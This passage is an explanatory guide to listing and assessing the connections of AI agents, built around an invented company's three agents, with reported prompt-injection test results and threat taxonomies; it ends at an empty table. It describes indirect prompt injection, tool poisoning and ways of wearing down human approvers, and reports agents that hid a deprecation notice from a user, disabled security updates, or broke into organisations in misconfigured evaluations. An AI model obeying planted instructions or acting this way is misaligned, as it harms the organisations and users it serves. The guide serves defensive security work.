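# Attack surfaces of AI agents' connections: how to list, assess and monitor them

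## What an agent is connected to, and why a connection can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, which are functions it can call, such as "send email" or "run query". A chatbot gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can send a message, change a record or run a command itself. To do this it needs connections, which an attacker can also use. A connection is a link through which the agent receives content or acts on another system, such as a mailbox, a folder of files, a code repository, a database, a cloud account or another agent.

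The Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that every component of an agent widens its attack surface. They advised organisations to give agents only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is strict, and a company whose agents pay refunds or write code is already not following it.

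Tarn Instruments is an invented company that sells measuring equipment and runs three agents. The support agent answers customers' e-mail, looks up orders and pays refunds. The coding agent works in the company's repositories and build pipeline. The operations agent manages the cloud accounts, uses a web browser and passes tasks to the other two.

### One request through the loop

An agent works in a loop, which *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), divides into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute it and update the state. The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. The model writes out the name of a tool and its inputs, and the surrounding program runs the tool, so the model never accesses a mailbox or database directly. The result goes into the context, which is the text the model reads before choosing its next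 step. The context also holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool.

Suppose an employee at Tarn asks the support agent to deal with a new message about order 4417.

| Step | What happens | Outside text that enters | Authority the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee types the request | None | None |
| 2 | The agent fetches the message | The customer's e-mail | Read access to the support mailbox |
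| 3 | The agent looks up the order | A delivery note that the customer typed at checkout | Read access to the order database |
| 4 | The agent pays a refund | None | Power to spend the company's money |
| 5 | The agent sends a reply | None | The right to write in the company's name |

The outside text at step 3 is easy to overlook because Tarn owns the database, but a stranger wrote one of its fields, and the agent reads that field along with the rest. The field is untrusted content, meaning text, images or data that someone outside the organisation's control can write and an agent may read. An organisation's own systems can contain untrusted content, so ownership is not a reliable way to tell who wrote it.

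At every step after the first, the agent also presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets it act on another system. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that attackers can steal credentials when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly. An attacker with a stolen credential can act under the agent's identity without having to fool the model.

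Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools that other programs offer. These programs, called tool servers, may run on the agent's machine or elsewhere on a network. A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Tool servers and skills also put text into the context. The model reads each tool's description, so whoever writes it may be able to influence the model (an attack known as tool poisoning).

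### What counts as attack surface

The idea of an attack surface is older than agents. Michael Howard introduced it informally for the Windows operating system, and Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, turned it into something that one can calculate. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, later took the work to a journal. On the 2007 definition, a system's attack surface is the part of its resources that an attacker can use to cause damage, and it consists of three sets:

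- M, the entry points and exit points: functions that receive data from outside the system or send data out of it.
- C, the channels: the means by which outsiders communicate with the system, such as a network socket.
- I, the untrusted data items: stored things such as files, cookies and database records that both the system and the attacker can reach, so that the attacker can leave something there for the system to read later.

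Tarn's mail tool is an entry point when it fetches messages and an exit point when it sends them. The network link to the mail server is a channel, and the delivery note is an untrusted data item.

Simply counting these resources would mislead, because a function that runs with administrator rights is worth more to an attacker than one that runs without them. Manadhata and colleagues therefore weight each resource by its damage potential divided by the attacker's effort. They estimate damage potential from the privilege of a function, the protocol of a channel or the type of a data item, and effort from the access rights that the attacker must first acquire. Writing *der* for this damage-effort ratio, the measurement is three sums:

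⟨ Σ der(m) over M, Σ der(c) over C, Σ der(d) over I ⟩

The result is useful for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers or two versions of one product. It is not a count of bugs, but a larger surface means an attacker who exploits a bug is likely to need less effort and do more damage.

Two parts of this scheme fit agents badly. One is the weighting of data by type. In 2007 it made sense to rank a file above an entry in the Windows registry, because only the file can contain executable code. That distinction matters much less for a language model. The operator's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's e-mail all reach the model as text, so even a channel built for data, such as a delivery note of two hundred characters, can carry an instruction.

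The other is the separation between one function and the next. Manadhata and colleagues allowed for indirect entry points, which are functions that receive outside data through another function. They could not find a tool to trace these automatically, so their totals were underestimates. In an agent, nearly every tool is an indirect entry point, because the model writes each tool's input from a context that contains the results of all earlier tool calls.

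Some invented scores show how much this matters. Say that Tarn's refund function has a damage potential of 5, and that without an agent an attacker needs a manager's login to use it, an effort of 5. The ratio is 1. Now let an agent that reads the public mailbox call the same function. The only access the attacker needs is the ability to send an e-mail, an effort of 1, and the ratio rises to 5, although nobody has changed the refund function at all. (Effort here covers access rights only. How hard it is to talk the model round is a separate matter.)

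### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in untrusted content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls this agent hijacking. A prompt injection is direct when the person typing to the agent tries to override its rules.

In an example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant picks a project and copies it to the machine. The project's README file contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a program from the attacker's site. If the assistant treats that line as part of its task, it runs the program. The attacker only needs to be able to publish a README. The user's request is reasonable, and every tool works as its maker intended.

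Developers train models to ignore such text, and the newest models are much better at it than those of a year ago. The most recent independent figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. Gray Swan is a security company that also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control over the findings. The tracker measures the probability that a model is compromised across 15 different attacks, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (UA.News). *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (iAfrica) reported the best and worst results, and *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (Fakti.bg) added a result for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

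Two earlier publications give results on other sets of Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model OpenAI released in September, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) relays a comparison that includes the model Anthropic released in the summer.

| Model | Attack set | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
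| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Frontier Hazard Tracker, December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Same | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Same | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Same | 94.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,810 attacks in coding, computer use and tool use; safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Same 1,810 attacks | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios of coding, tool use and graphical interfaces | 2.0% |
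| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Same 1,130 attacks | 20.0% |

Models cannot be ranked by comparing figures from different attack sets. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is 27.0% in one test and 20.0% in another, a larger gap than the one between Astra and Opus 5. The gap between the top and bottom of the December tracker, however, is far too wide for the choice of attacks to explain. iAfrica reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. Nvidia helped Gray Swan build twelve of the tracker's seventeen benchmarks, and its own model came last on this one, which is at least mild evidence against favouritism. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 17 November.

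Developers' own tests tend to give lower attack success rates. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its internal evaluation, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure is an average over single queries, and the attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* pointed out that such percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

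The setting matters about as much as the model. VentureBeat reviewed Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and reported that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. Opus 5 does far better. The Space Lab reported that in Anthropic's browser test, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios after Anthropic added a probe that scans what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before they run.

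These numbers may understate Tarn's risk, because a stranger who writes to the support mailbox can send more than fifteen messages. The averages may also hide scenarios that are easier to attack. Single attempts succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time, and if every scenario were equally hard to attack, that rate would compound to about 3% over fifteen tries. The reported figure is 2.0%, which suggests that the successes cluster in a few scenarios where the model fails more often than average. Tarn also can't count on noticing a successful attack. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user's knowledge. Gray Swan designed the competition with the British and American government AI institutes and several laboratories. The 464 participants made more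 than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model was compromised at least once.

The Decoder, in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, noted that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dehghantanha's working rule is to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is pessimistic about how the best models of late 2026 would handle any single message. It still seems the right assumption for actions that nobody can undo, and it is close to an accurate description of an agent built on a model at the bottom of the tracker.

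### The confused deputy

An injected instruction does harm because the agent has powers that the attacker lacks. Security engineers knew about this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One user, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the billing records.

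Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not specify which it was using for a given action. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could pass only one he already had.

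Hardy also observed that the code for writing the debugging output was correct at first, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The same can happen at Tarn. A hostile message can do limited harm through an agent that only summarises customers' e-mail, but reading that e-mail becomes dangerous once the agent also has the refund tool. Agents are also easier to misdirect than the compiler was, because anyone whose text reaches an agent's context can try, while only the person running the compiler could misdirect it.

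### Three ways in which a connection fails

A connection can bring in hostile instructions. The README file, the customer's e-mail and the delivery note can all carry them. The risk depends on who can write the content, and it exists even if the connection's software has no bugs and its credential allows only reading.

A connection can run hostile or faulty code. A tool server, a plugin or a script inside a skill is software and can have the same weaknesses as any other software. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws, each allowing an attacker to execute code, in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models. Dehghantanha also describes a calculator plugin that works normally until certain prompts trigger unauthorised actions with the agent's privileges. Because the harmful code runs outside the model, it can do damage even if the model resists every injection.

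A connection can also give an agent too much authority, which other people can then use. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs. The insider didn't need to hide an instruction in a document or tamper with a tool, because the agent's credential allowed more than patching required. Such a credential breaks the rule of least privilege, which says that each agent should have only the access its task needs.

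Real attacks can combine these failures. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's broad access to financial systems, and then changes contracts and approves payments under an identity that looks legitimate in the audit logs. Each failure still needs its own fix, because repairing one leaves the others open. Filtering the content that Tarn's support agent reads does not fix a flaw in its mail server software, and patching that software does not lower the largest refund the agent can pay. Anyone assessing a connection therefore has to find out who can write the content that comes through it, whose code runs behind it, and what its credential permits beyond the task.

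## Listing every agent, connection and credential

An organisation can only assess the connections it knows about. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to keep a trusted registry of their agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key missing from it.

The first version of such a list is usually incomplete. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's estimate that security teams see about a third of the AI software in their organisations. The vendor sells discovery tools and studied its own customers, so the fraction is a rough guide at best. Asking employees helps, but the paper also cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. Tarn therefore also has to search for agents that employees don't report.

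### Where to look

Employees' laptops are a good place to start, because agents that use MCP list their tool servers in configuration files with known names. Anthropic's Claude Code uses `.claude.json` in the user's home folder, OpenAI's Codex uses `.codex/config.toml`, and the Cursor editor uses `.cursor/mcp.json`. A script that collects these files from every machine can find agents even when they are not running. Many agents also read a file inside each project, such as `.mcp.json`, so a search limited to home folders misses the servers declared there.

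A home-made agent may have no configuration file. Canale and Soulis compared the traces of Claude Code with those of a short Python script that called a model and ran commands. Claude Code left all six kinds of evidence they looked for, including an installed extension and a history folder. The script left only an open connection to the model provider and the command shell it had started, both of which disappear when the script stops. A scan of the laptop's main system also misses agents inside virtual machines or containers, which are sealed-off environments on the same computer.

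Business applications for mail, file storage and customer records keep lists of the outside programs that users have given access to. An administrator can usually see who approved each program and what it can access. These lists show agents that run entirely on another company's servers and leave nothing on a laptop. They don't show an agent that uses an employee's own login, because the application records its actions as the employee's.

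Cloud audit logs record which identity called which function, and when. At Tarn they would show every identity that deployed software last month, including any that nobody remembers creating. They would not show identities that did nothing in that period, so Tarn also has to export the full list of identities and permissions from the account settings. If two agents share a key, the logs record them as one identity. Cloud providers also often don't log individual data reads until the customer turns that logging on.

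A company can find agents by checking outgoing traffic for connections to model providers. Its web proxy can log these connections, but it can't distinguish an approved program from an unapproved script that calls the same provider. The proxy also misses models that run locally on a laptop, and traffic from laptops outside the company network unless they have the proxy's software installed.

Searching instead for agent-like behaviour, such as a program holding an internet connection open while it runs commands, can also flag programs that are not agents. Canale and Soulis tested two such rules on one Windows workstation, using 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, with five repetitions. Both rules flagged every "behavioural twin", a program that acts like an agent but connects to a service with no AI behind it. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which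 service a program connects to, flagged none of the twins. It found every agent in most runs, although it detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three. Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank detectors, but any rule that ignores the identity of the service cannot distinguish the twins from agents.

Traffic also matters because an agent can connect to outside services without a tool server. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, argues that a coding agent with unrestricted internet access has almost no reason to use MCP, since it can call those services directly. For such an agent, Tarn should record the open internet access as a connection, along with every key the agent can read.

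For agents that Tarn builds itself, the source code names the tools, the server addresses and the places where the program looks for credentials. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a way to build a graph of these dependencies without running the agent. The source code won't show a server that an employee added by hand after installation.

Network scans find AI software that listens for requests from other machines, such as a model server that somebody set up for an experiment and forgot. Ordinary scanners do this badly, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its own open-source scanner. Established scanners' databases mostly lack entries for AI components. Many AI projects also number their versions irregularly (one uses build numbers such as b7824), which causes errors in tools that compare versions to find known flaws.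 Tencent's scanner has rules for more than 75 components. No network scan will find a tool server that an agent starts on its own machine and communicates with through standard input and output, because that server opens no network port.

Tarn can join the results by credential, since the same key or role often turns up in several searches. A cloud role that appears in the audit log but belongs to no known agent may belong to one the searches missed, so it is worth investigating. Denying access to unlisted keys, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises, will reveal some of the remaining agents, because owners tend to report agents that stop working. Tarn should do this only after the searches, or it may interrupt work that customers depend on.

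### What to record for each connection

Each connection gets its own row, even when one agent has several or two of them run through the same server. The row needs these fields:

- Owner: a named person who can explain what the connection is for and has the authority to switch it off.
- Direction: whether content comes in, actions go out, or both.
- Writers: everyone who can write what the agent reads through it.
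- Actions allowed: everything the credential permits, including things the agent never does.
- Credential and lifetime: which key or role the agent presents, where it is stored and when it expires.
- Publisher and version: who wrote the software behind the connection, and exactly which code is running.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo an action, and how.

"Unknown" is a useful entry, because it gives somebody a question to answer. A blank may only mean that nobody has looked.

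The credential field should identify the key without containing it, because a list of working keys would be a valuable target for attackers. It should also record the key's lifetime, because many keys never expire, and a stolen one works until someone notices and replaces it. *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports an analysis of 5,200 open-source tool servers by Astrix, a security vendor, which found that 88% of the servers needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password.

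An agent program's version matters most on the day somebody publishes a flaw in it. On 28 October 2026 IBM published a bulletin on flaws in Langflow, a program for building agents. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that the flaws affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that attackers needed no account to exploit the two critical ones. A company that has the version on its list can look up whether it is affected, instead of searching its laptops and servers again while attackers read the same bulletin.

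A tool server's version number can mislead, because the packages the server depends on can change while the number stays the same. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a tool server in the laboratory of Corelight, a network security vendor. Its configuration named one exact release, but the server ran with 15 different sets of underlying packages over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles cryptography. The launcher installed the named release but ignored the project's lock file, which fixes the exact version of every underlying package. It fetched those packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

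Corelight then installed five servers from their lock files and started them directly. None of their package lists changed over two weeks and 457 starts. So Tarn should record the lock file or a fingerprint of the complete package list beside the version number. Frozen packages go out of date, so the connection's owner also has to schedule updates.

### Bills of materials for agents

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a system's components. Companies already use SBOMs to find out which products contain a vulnerable package. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* advised organisations to generate an SBOM for every deployed agent, covering plugins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions as well as code. It also advised them to pin the versions and treat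 tool descriptions as code.

If a publisher rewrites a mail tool's description, the agent's behaviour may change even though the program files stay the same. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore proposes recording each tool's name, description and inputs, which inputs are high-risk, and any approval step. A fingerprint of the description is enough to show later whether someone has edited it.

Other researchers have extended the standard formats. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) models its entry for a tool server on an SPDX package and adds permissions, such as letting a file manager read one folder and write to another. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses CycloneDX 1.6 to list the skills an agent depends on, with a fingerprint of each skill's content and its declared permissions, dependencies and known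 flaws. Because the format is standard, a company can load the list into the vulnerability software it already has.

None of this is yet a list of connections. A reviewer who knows that an agent contains a mail library still doesn't know whether the agent can send a message without approval. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) add fields for what an agent may do, including its credential's scope, its approval steps and the agents it can delegate to. They filled in their format for 13 open-source agents. By their count, it covers 14 of 16 things a reviewer would want to know, compared with 1 for an ordinary SBOM and 1.5 for one that describes AI models. They chose the 16 themselves, so the score is not an independent test, but ordinary SBOMs clearly were not designed to record this information.

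Tarn can record packages, servers and skills in CycloneDX or SPDX and its connections in a table, using the same identifiers in both. It doesn't need to wait for one format to become the standard.

### Abandoned servers that no dependency file lists

A bill of materials generated from a project's dependency file lists only what that file names. In November 2026 Glow Labs, a security vendor's research arm, published a study of tool servers that such a list misses. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, the researchers read transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, one its maintainers have told people to stop using. A typical request was to "set up a GitHub MCP". In the documented case, the agent chose an old Anthropic reference server, whose repository is archived and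 will receive no security updates, even though GitHub maintains its own server.

In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the old package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the package by name. The study left out sessions in which the agent chose a maintained server, so these percentages don't measure how often agents choose the old package. Help Net Security does not give the number of sessions.

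The explanation is plausible, and Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) gives the same one for command-line tools in general. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials and forum answers, while its replacement has only six months of them. A model trained on that material will tend to name the old tool.

Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025. The number of machines is lower, since one machine can download a package many times, but the downloads indicate continuing use. The researchers found four serious flaws in the servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An injected instruction can make the agent start any program on the machine instead of the browser, and the developer's permission to browse also covers this. Glow Labs had seen no attacks using this flaw.

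Existing inventories miss these servers because agents usually start them with `npx`, which downloads and runs a package in one step. The command doesn't add the package to the project's dependency file, where a dependency scanner would find it, or install an application that a software inventory would count. Security software on the laptop records a trusted program fetching a public package, which is routine for developers. The flaws also lack CVE numbers, the public identifiers that scanners use to look up known flaws.

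The configuration files name the servers, so Tarn can search them for deprecated packages under the prefix `@modelcontextprotocol` and switch to the service owner's server where one exists. Tarn should also check whether a package is deprecated before approving it, and it can't leave that check to the agent. In one session the agent looked up the package, received the deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and never told the user.

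### What a registry entry vouches for

A company's own registry records that somebody approved a particular version of an agent or server for a particular purpose. That approval goes out of date. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, the organisation reviewed an agent's permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents later came to rely on that agent. Each entry in Tarn's registry should therefore include the approver's name, the approval date and the next review date.

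Public registries help people find tool servers but verify little about them. The official MCP Registry requires a publisher to show control of the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counted about 78,000 listings on 5 December 2026, each with a name, a package and sometimes a description. Control of a name is useful evidence of who published a server, but it doesn't show that the code is safe, that anyone still maintains it or that the copy on a laptop matches the listing.

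The abandoned reference servers did come from Anthropic, so a check of the publisher would have passed them. The opposite happened on 29 October 2026, when a tampered version of the Claude Code extension appeared on the marketplace of the Cursor editor. Anthropic had not made it. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reported that it stayed up for about eleven hours and tried to set up remote access for the attacker. Tarn should therefore copy the publisher from the installed software's signature or source, since anyone can put a familiar product name on a listing. (Vetting what a marketplace offers is a separate job.)

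### Tarn's nine connections

In the tables below, A is Tarn's support agent, B its coding agent and C its operations agent. For readability, the tables leave out the refund tool, C's browser and the tasks C hands to A and B, each of which would need its own rows. The first table lists each agent's inputs and what it can do.

| No. | Connection | Direction | Who can write what the agent reads | Actions allowed | Can Tarn undo them? |
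|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the ticket inbox | In | Anyone with an e-mail address | Read all tickets | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | A reads the customer database | In | Customers, through delivery notes and other free text; staff | Read every customer's record | Nothing to undo |
| 3 | A sends e-mail | Out | Nobody | Write to any address in Tarn's name | No |
| 4 | A passes tasks to B | Out from A, into B | A, and through it anyone who sends a ticket | Request any code change | Only before B acts |
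| 5 | B reads and writes the repository | Both | Developers; authors of outside code that they copy in | Read and change all code | Yes, from the repository's history |
| 6 | B uses an outside tool server | Both | The server's publisher; authors of the pages it fetches | Call any tool the server offers | Depends on the tool |
| 7 | B sends deployment requests to C | Out from B, into C | B, and through it the writers in rows 4 to 6 | Request any release | Only before C acts |
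| 8 | C holds a deployment role | Out | Nobody, apart from the cloud provider's status messages | Change or delete any live service | Releases yes; deleted data only from a backup |
| 9 | C reads logs | In | Anyone whose requests the services log | Read all logs | Nothing to undo |

The second table covers who answers for each connection and what it runs on.

| No. | Owner | Credential and lifetime | Publisher and version |
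|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of support | Mailbox token, renewed hourly | Mail provider's hosted service |
| 2 | Head of support | Database password, no expiry | Tarn, 2.3 |
| 3 | Head of support | Same token as row 1 | Mail provider's hosted service |
| 4 | Unknown | Internal key, no expiry | Tarn, 1.1 |
| 5 | Head of development | Repository token, 90 days | Repository host's service |
| 6 | A developer who has left | Key in a laptop's configuration file, no expiry | Outside publisher; release fixed, packages underneath unknown |
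| 7 | Head of development | Same key as row 4 | Tarn, 1.1 |
| 8 | IT manager | Deployment role, one-hour sessions | Cloud provider's hosted service |
| 9 | IT manager | Read-only role, one-hour sessions | Cloud provider's hosted service |

Row 9 is easy to get wrong because logs seem internal. A web server's log may contain the address a visitor requested and the name their browser reported, and a stranger can choose both. "Nothing to undo" means only that reading changes nothing. Tarn still cannot take back a customer's record once it has left the company.

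The credential column shows that rows 4 and 7 use the same key, which the first table does not show. If C accepts requests from anyone who holds that key, A can send deployment requests straight to C. Everyone at Tarn who drew the system believed this tenth connection did not exist. Rows 4 and 6 need owners before anyone can fix them. Deciding which connections to cut first requires a separate analysis of how they combine.

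### Testing the connections that should be closed

The list should also include connections that someone has forbidden, removed or never meant to create, such as the one from A to C. A setting or diagram records what someone intended, but a test can show whether the connection works anyway. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

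Langflow's developers had already tried to fix the vulnerability that IBM described in October. The program logged users in automatically by default, and as Trent explains, an anonymous request to its login address returned a full administrator session. Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the session's token but still let anyone request a new one, so a reviewer who only read that the developers had dealt with the problem would have wrongly marked it closed. Yang and colleagues point out that even the source code cannot, in general, prove that a running service is open to people without a login, because that also depends on how someone has configured it.

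At Tarn, an engineer runs the test from A's machine with A's credentials, sending C a harmless request, such as one to deploy an empty test service. C should refuse it. The engineer can test blocked internet access by trying to contact an outside server that Tarn owns, and a cancelled key by trying to use it again. Running the test from an administrator's laptop would prove little, because different network rules and credentials apply there.

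After withdrawing a permission, Tarn should repeat the test on an agent that has been running since before the change, because a restart may clear the agent's stored permission decisions and make the connection look closed. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a support agent keeps relying on stored decisions after an attacker has compromised a connected component, so it can still call account functions that should have needed a fresh check.

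## Classifying the threats with the published lists

Tarn's inventory shows that anyone with an e-mail address can write to its support agent, but it doesn't show what such a person might try. To help work that out, a reviewer can check each connection against the lists of agent failures that security specialists have compiled. Microsoft describes its list as a threat modelling tool, not a compliance checklist. It advises reviewers to ask whether each failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it.

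Several published lists now cover threats to agents. They overlap heavily, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from sorting the same attacks by different criteria.

### Interface, technique and consequence

Suppose a message to Tarn's inbox hides an instruction to send the attacker another customer's record. The interface attacked is the mailbox, so the head of support has to deal with it. The technique is indirect prompt injection, so a tester knows what to try. The consequence is theft of personal data, which helps a manager decide how much to spend on preventing it.

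*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) shows how much the choice matters. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and reach through messaging apps. The paper sorts 470 security advisories about OpenClaw by interface. The gateway that links the agent's components accounts for 121 of them, the message channels for 119, and the model's context for only 11.

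They then marked the stages of an attack at which each interface is useful to an attacker. Five of the six stages come from ATT&CK, a catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. They added the sixth, context manipulation, in which the attacker changes the information the model relies on without running any code. They marked the message channels as useful in the first two stages, initial access and context manipulation, and the gateway as useful only from execution onwards. A developer who went by the counts alone would start with the gateway, and could fix every flaw in it while attackers could still get in through the message channels.

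The low figure for the context, eleven advisories, is weak evidence of how often injections succeed. An advisory usually describes a flaw that a developer can fix in the code, and a model's tendency to follow hostile text is not that kind of flaw.

### What the main lists sort

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes top-ten lists of security risks. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December of that year. Giskard (2025), a vendor of AI testing tools, gives the ten entries:

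- ASI01: agent goal hijack
- ASI02: tool misuse and exploitation
- ASI03: identity and privilege abuse
- ASI04: agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- ASI05: unexpected code execution
- ASI06: memory and context poisoning
- ASI07: insecure inter-agent communication
- ASI08: cascading failures
- ASI09: human-agent trust exploitation
- ASI10: rogue agents

The list includes an interface (inter-agent communication), a technique (memory poisoning) and a consequence (cascading failure), so a single incident can belong under all three. This overlap does no harm in a design review, but it makes the list a poor basis for counting incidents.

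OWASP's separate list for MCP covers weaknesses in tool servers and in how organisations run them. Some entries describe missing controls, such as audit logs, or servers that nobody approved. The list was still in beta in November 2026, so its entries may change.

ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE, sorts threats by attacker technique and groups the techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed new techniques for agents, including taking credentials from an agent's configuration and sending data out through the agent's own tools. MITRE (2026) reported that one project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS.

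The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies divide the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. These groups mostly describe where a problem starts, and they include accidents as well as attacks. Under behaviour, for example, the agencies describe an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. The groups also overlap. The agencies place their scenario of a support-ticket agent under design and configuration, but it also involves excessive access, and it ends with the attacker moving on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

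Both academic surveys record the different attributes of an attack separately. Dehghantanha records its entry point, goal and path. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) puts each attack into exactly one of eight classes according to the mechanism that makes it work, and records its entry point, trigger and impact in separate fields. For instance, an attack that misleads an agent through a poisoned tool description is classed under tools rather than prompt injection, because the attacker had to manipulate the tool's interface.

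### Microsoft's seven additions

Microsoft based the first version of its list, in April 2025, largely on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling across the company and its early experience. For version 2.0, in June 2026, it drew on twelve months of attacks by its red team, the staff who try to break into systems to test them. Microsoft says this work confirmed some of its predictions and disproved others. Version 2.0 added seven failure modes.

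| Addition | What happens | Specific evidence in Microsoft's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool server or prompt template brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour | 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | None |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check | None |
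| Visual attack on computer-use agents | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for the agent | Operational experience, without details |
| Session context contamination | Data planted early in a session biases later steps | Testers found it highly effective and difficult to detect |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious server misleads the agent or overrides a trusted server | 99 CVEs for MCP software in 2025 |
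| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for asking approval | Many of the most damaging attacks depended on it, and often the testers only had to ask |

Microsoft says that operational data justified all seven, but the published evidence is stronger for some than for others. The 99 CVEs don't quite match their category, since much of that category concerns misleading text rather than software flaws.

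Bypassing human approval, an older entry, was the failure the testers exploited most consistently. They wore reviewers down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. At Tarn, both methods could work on an employee who approves refunds all day.

### The ticket inbox under each list

The table below classifies a hostile e-mail to Tarn's support inbox. The ATLAS codes come from Dehghantanha's mapping.

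| List | Main category | What else may apply |
|---|---|---|
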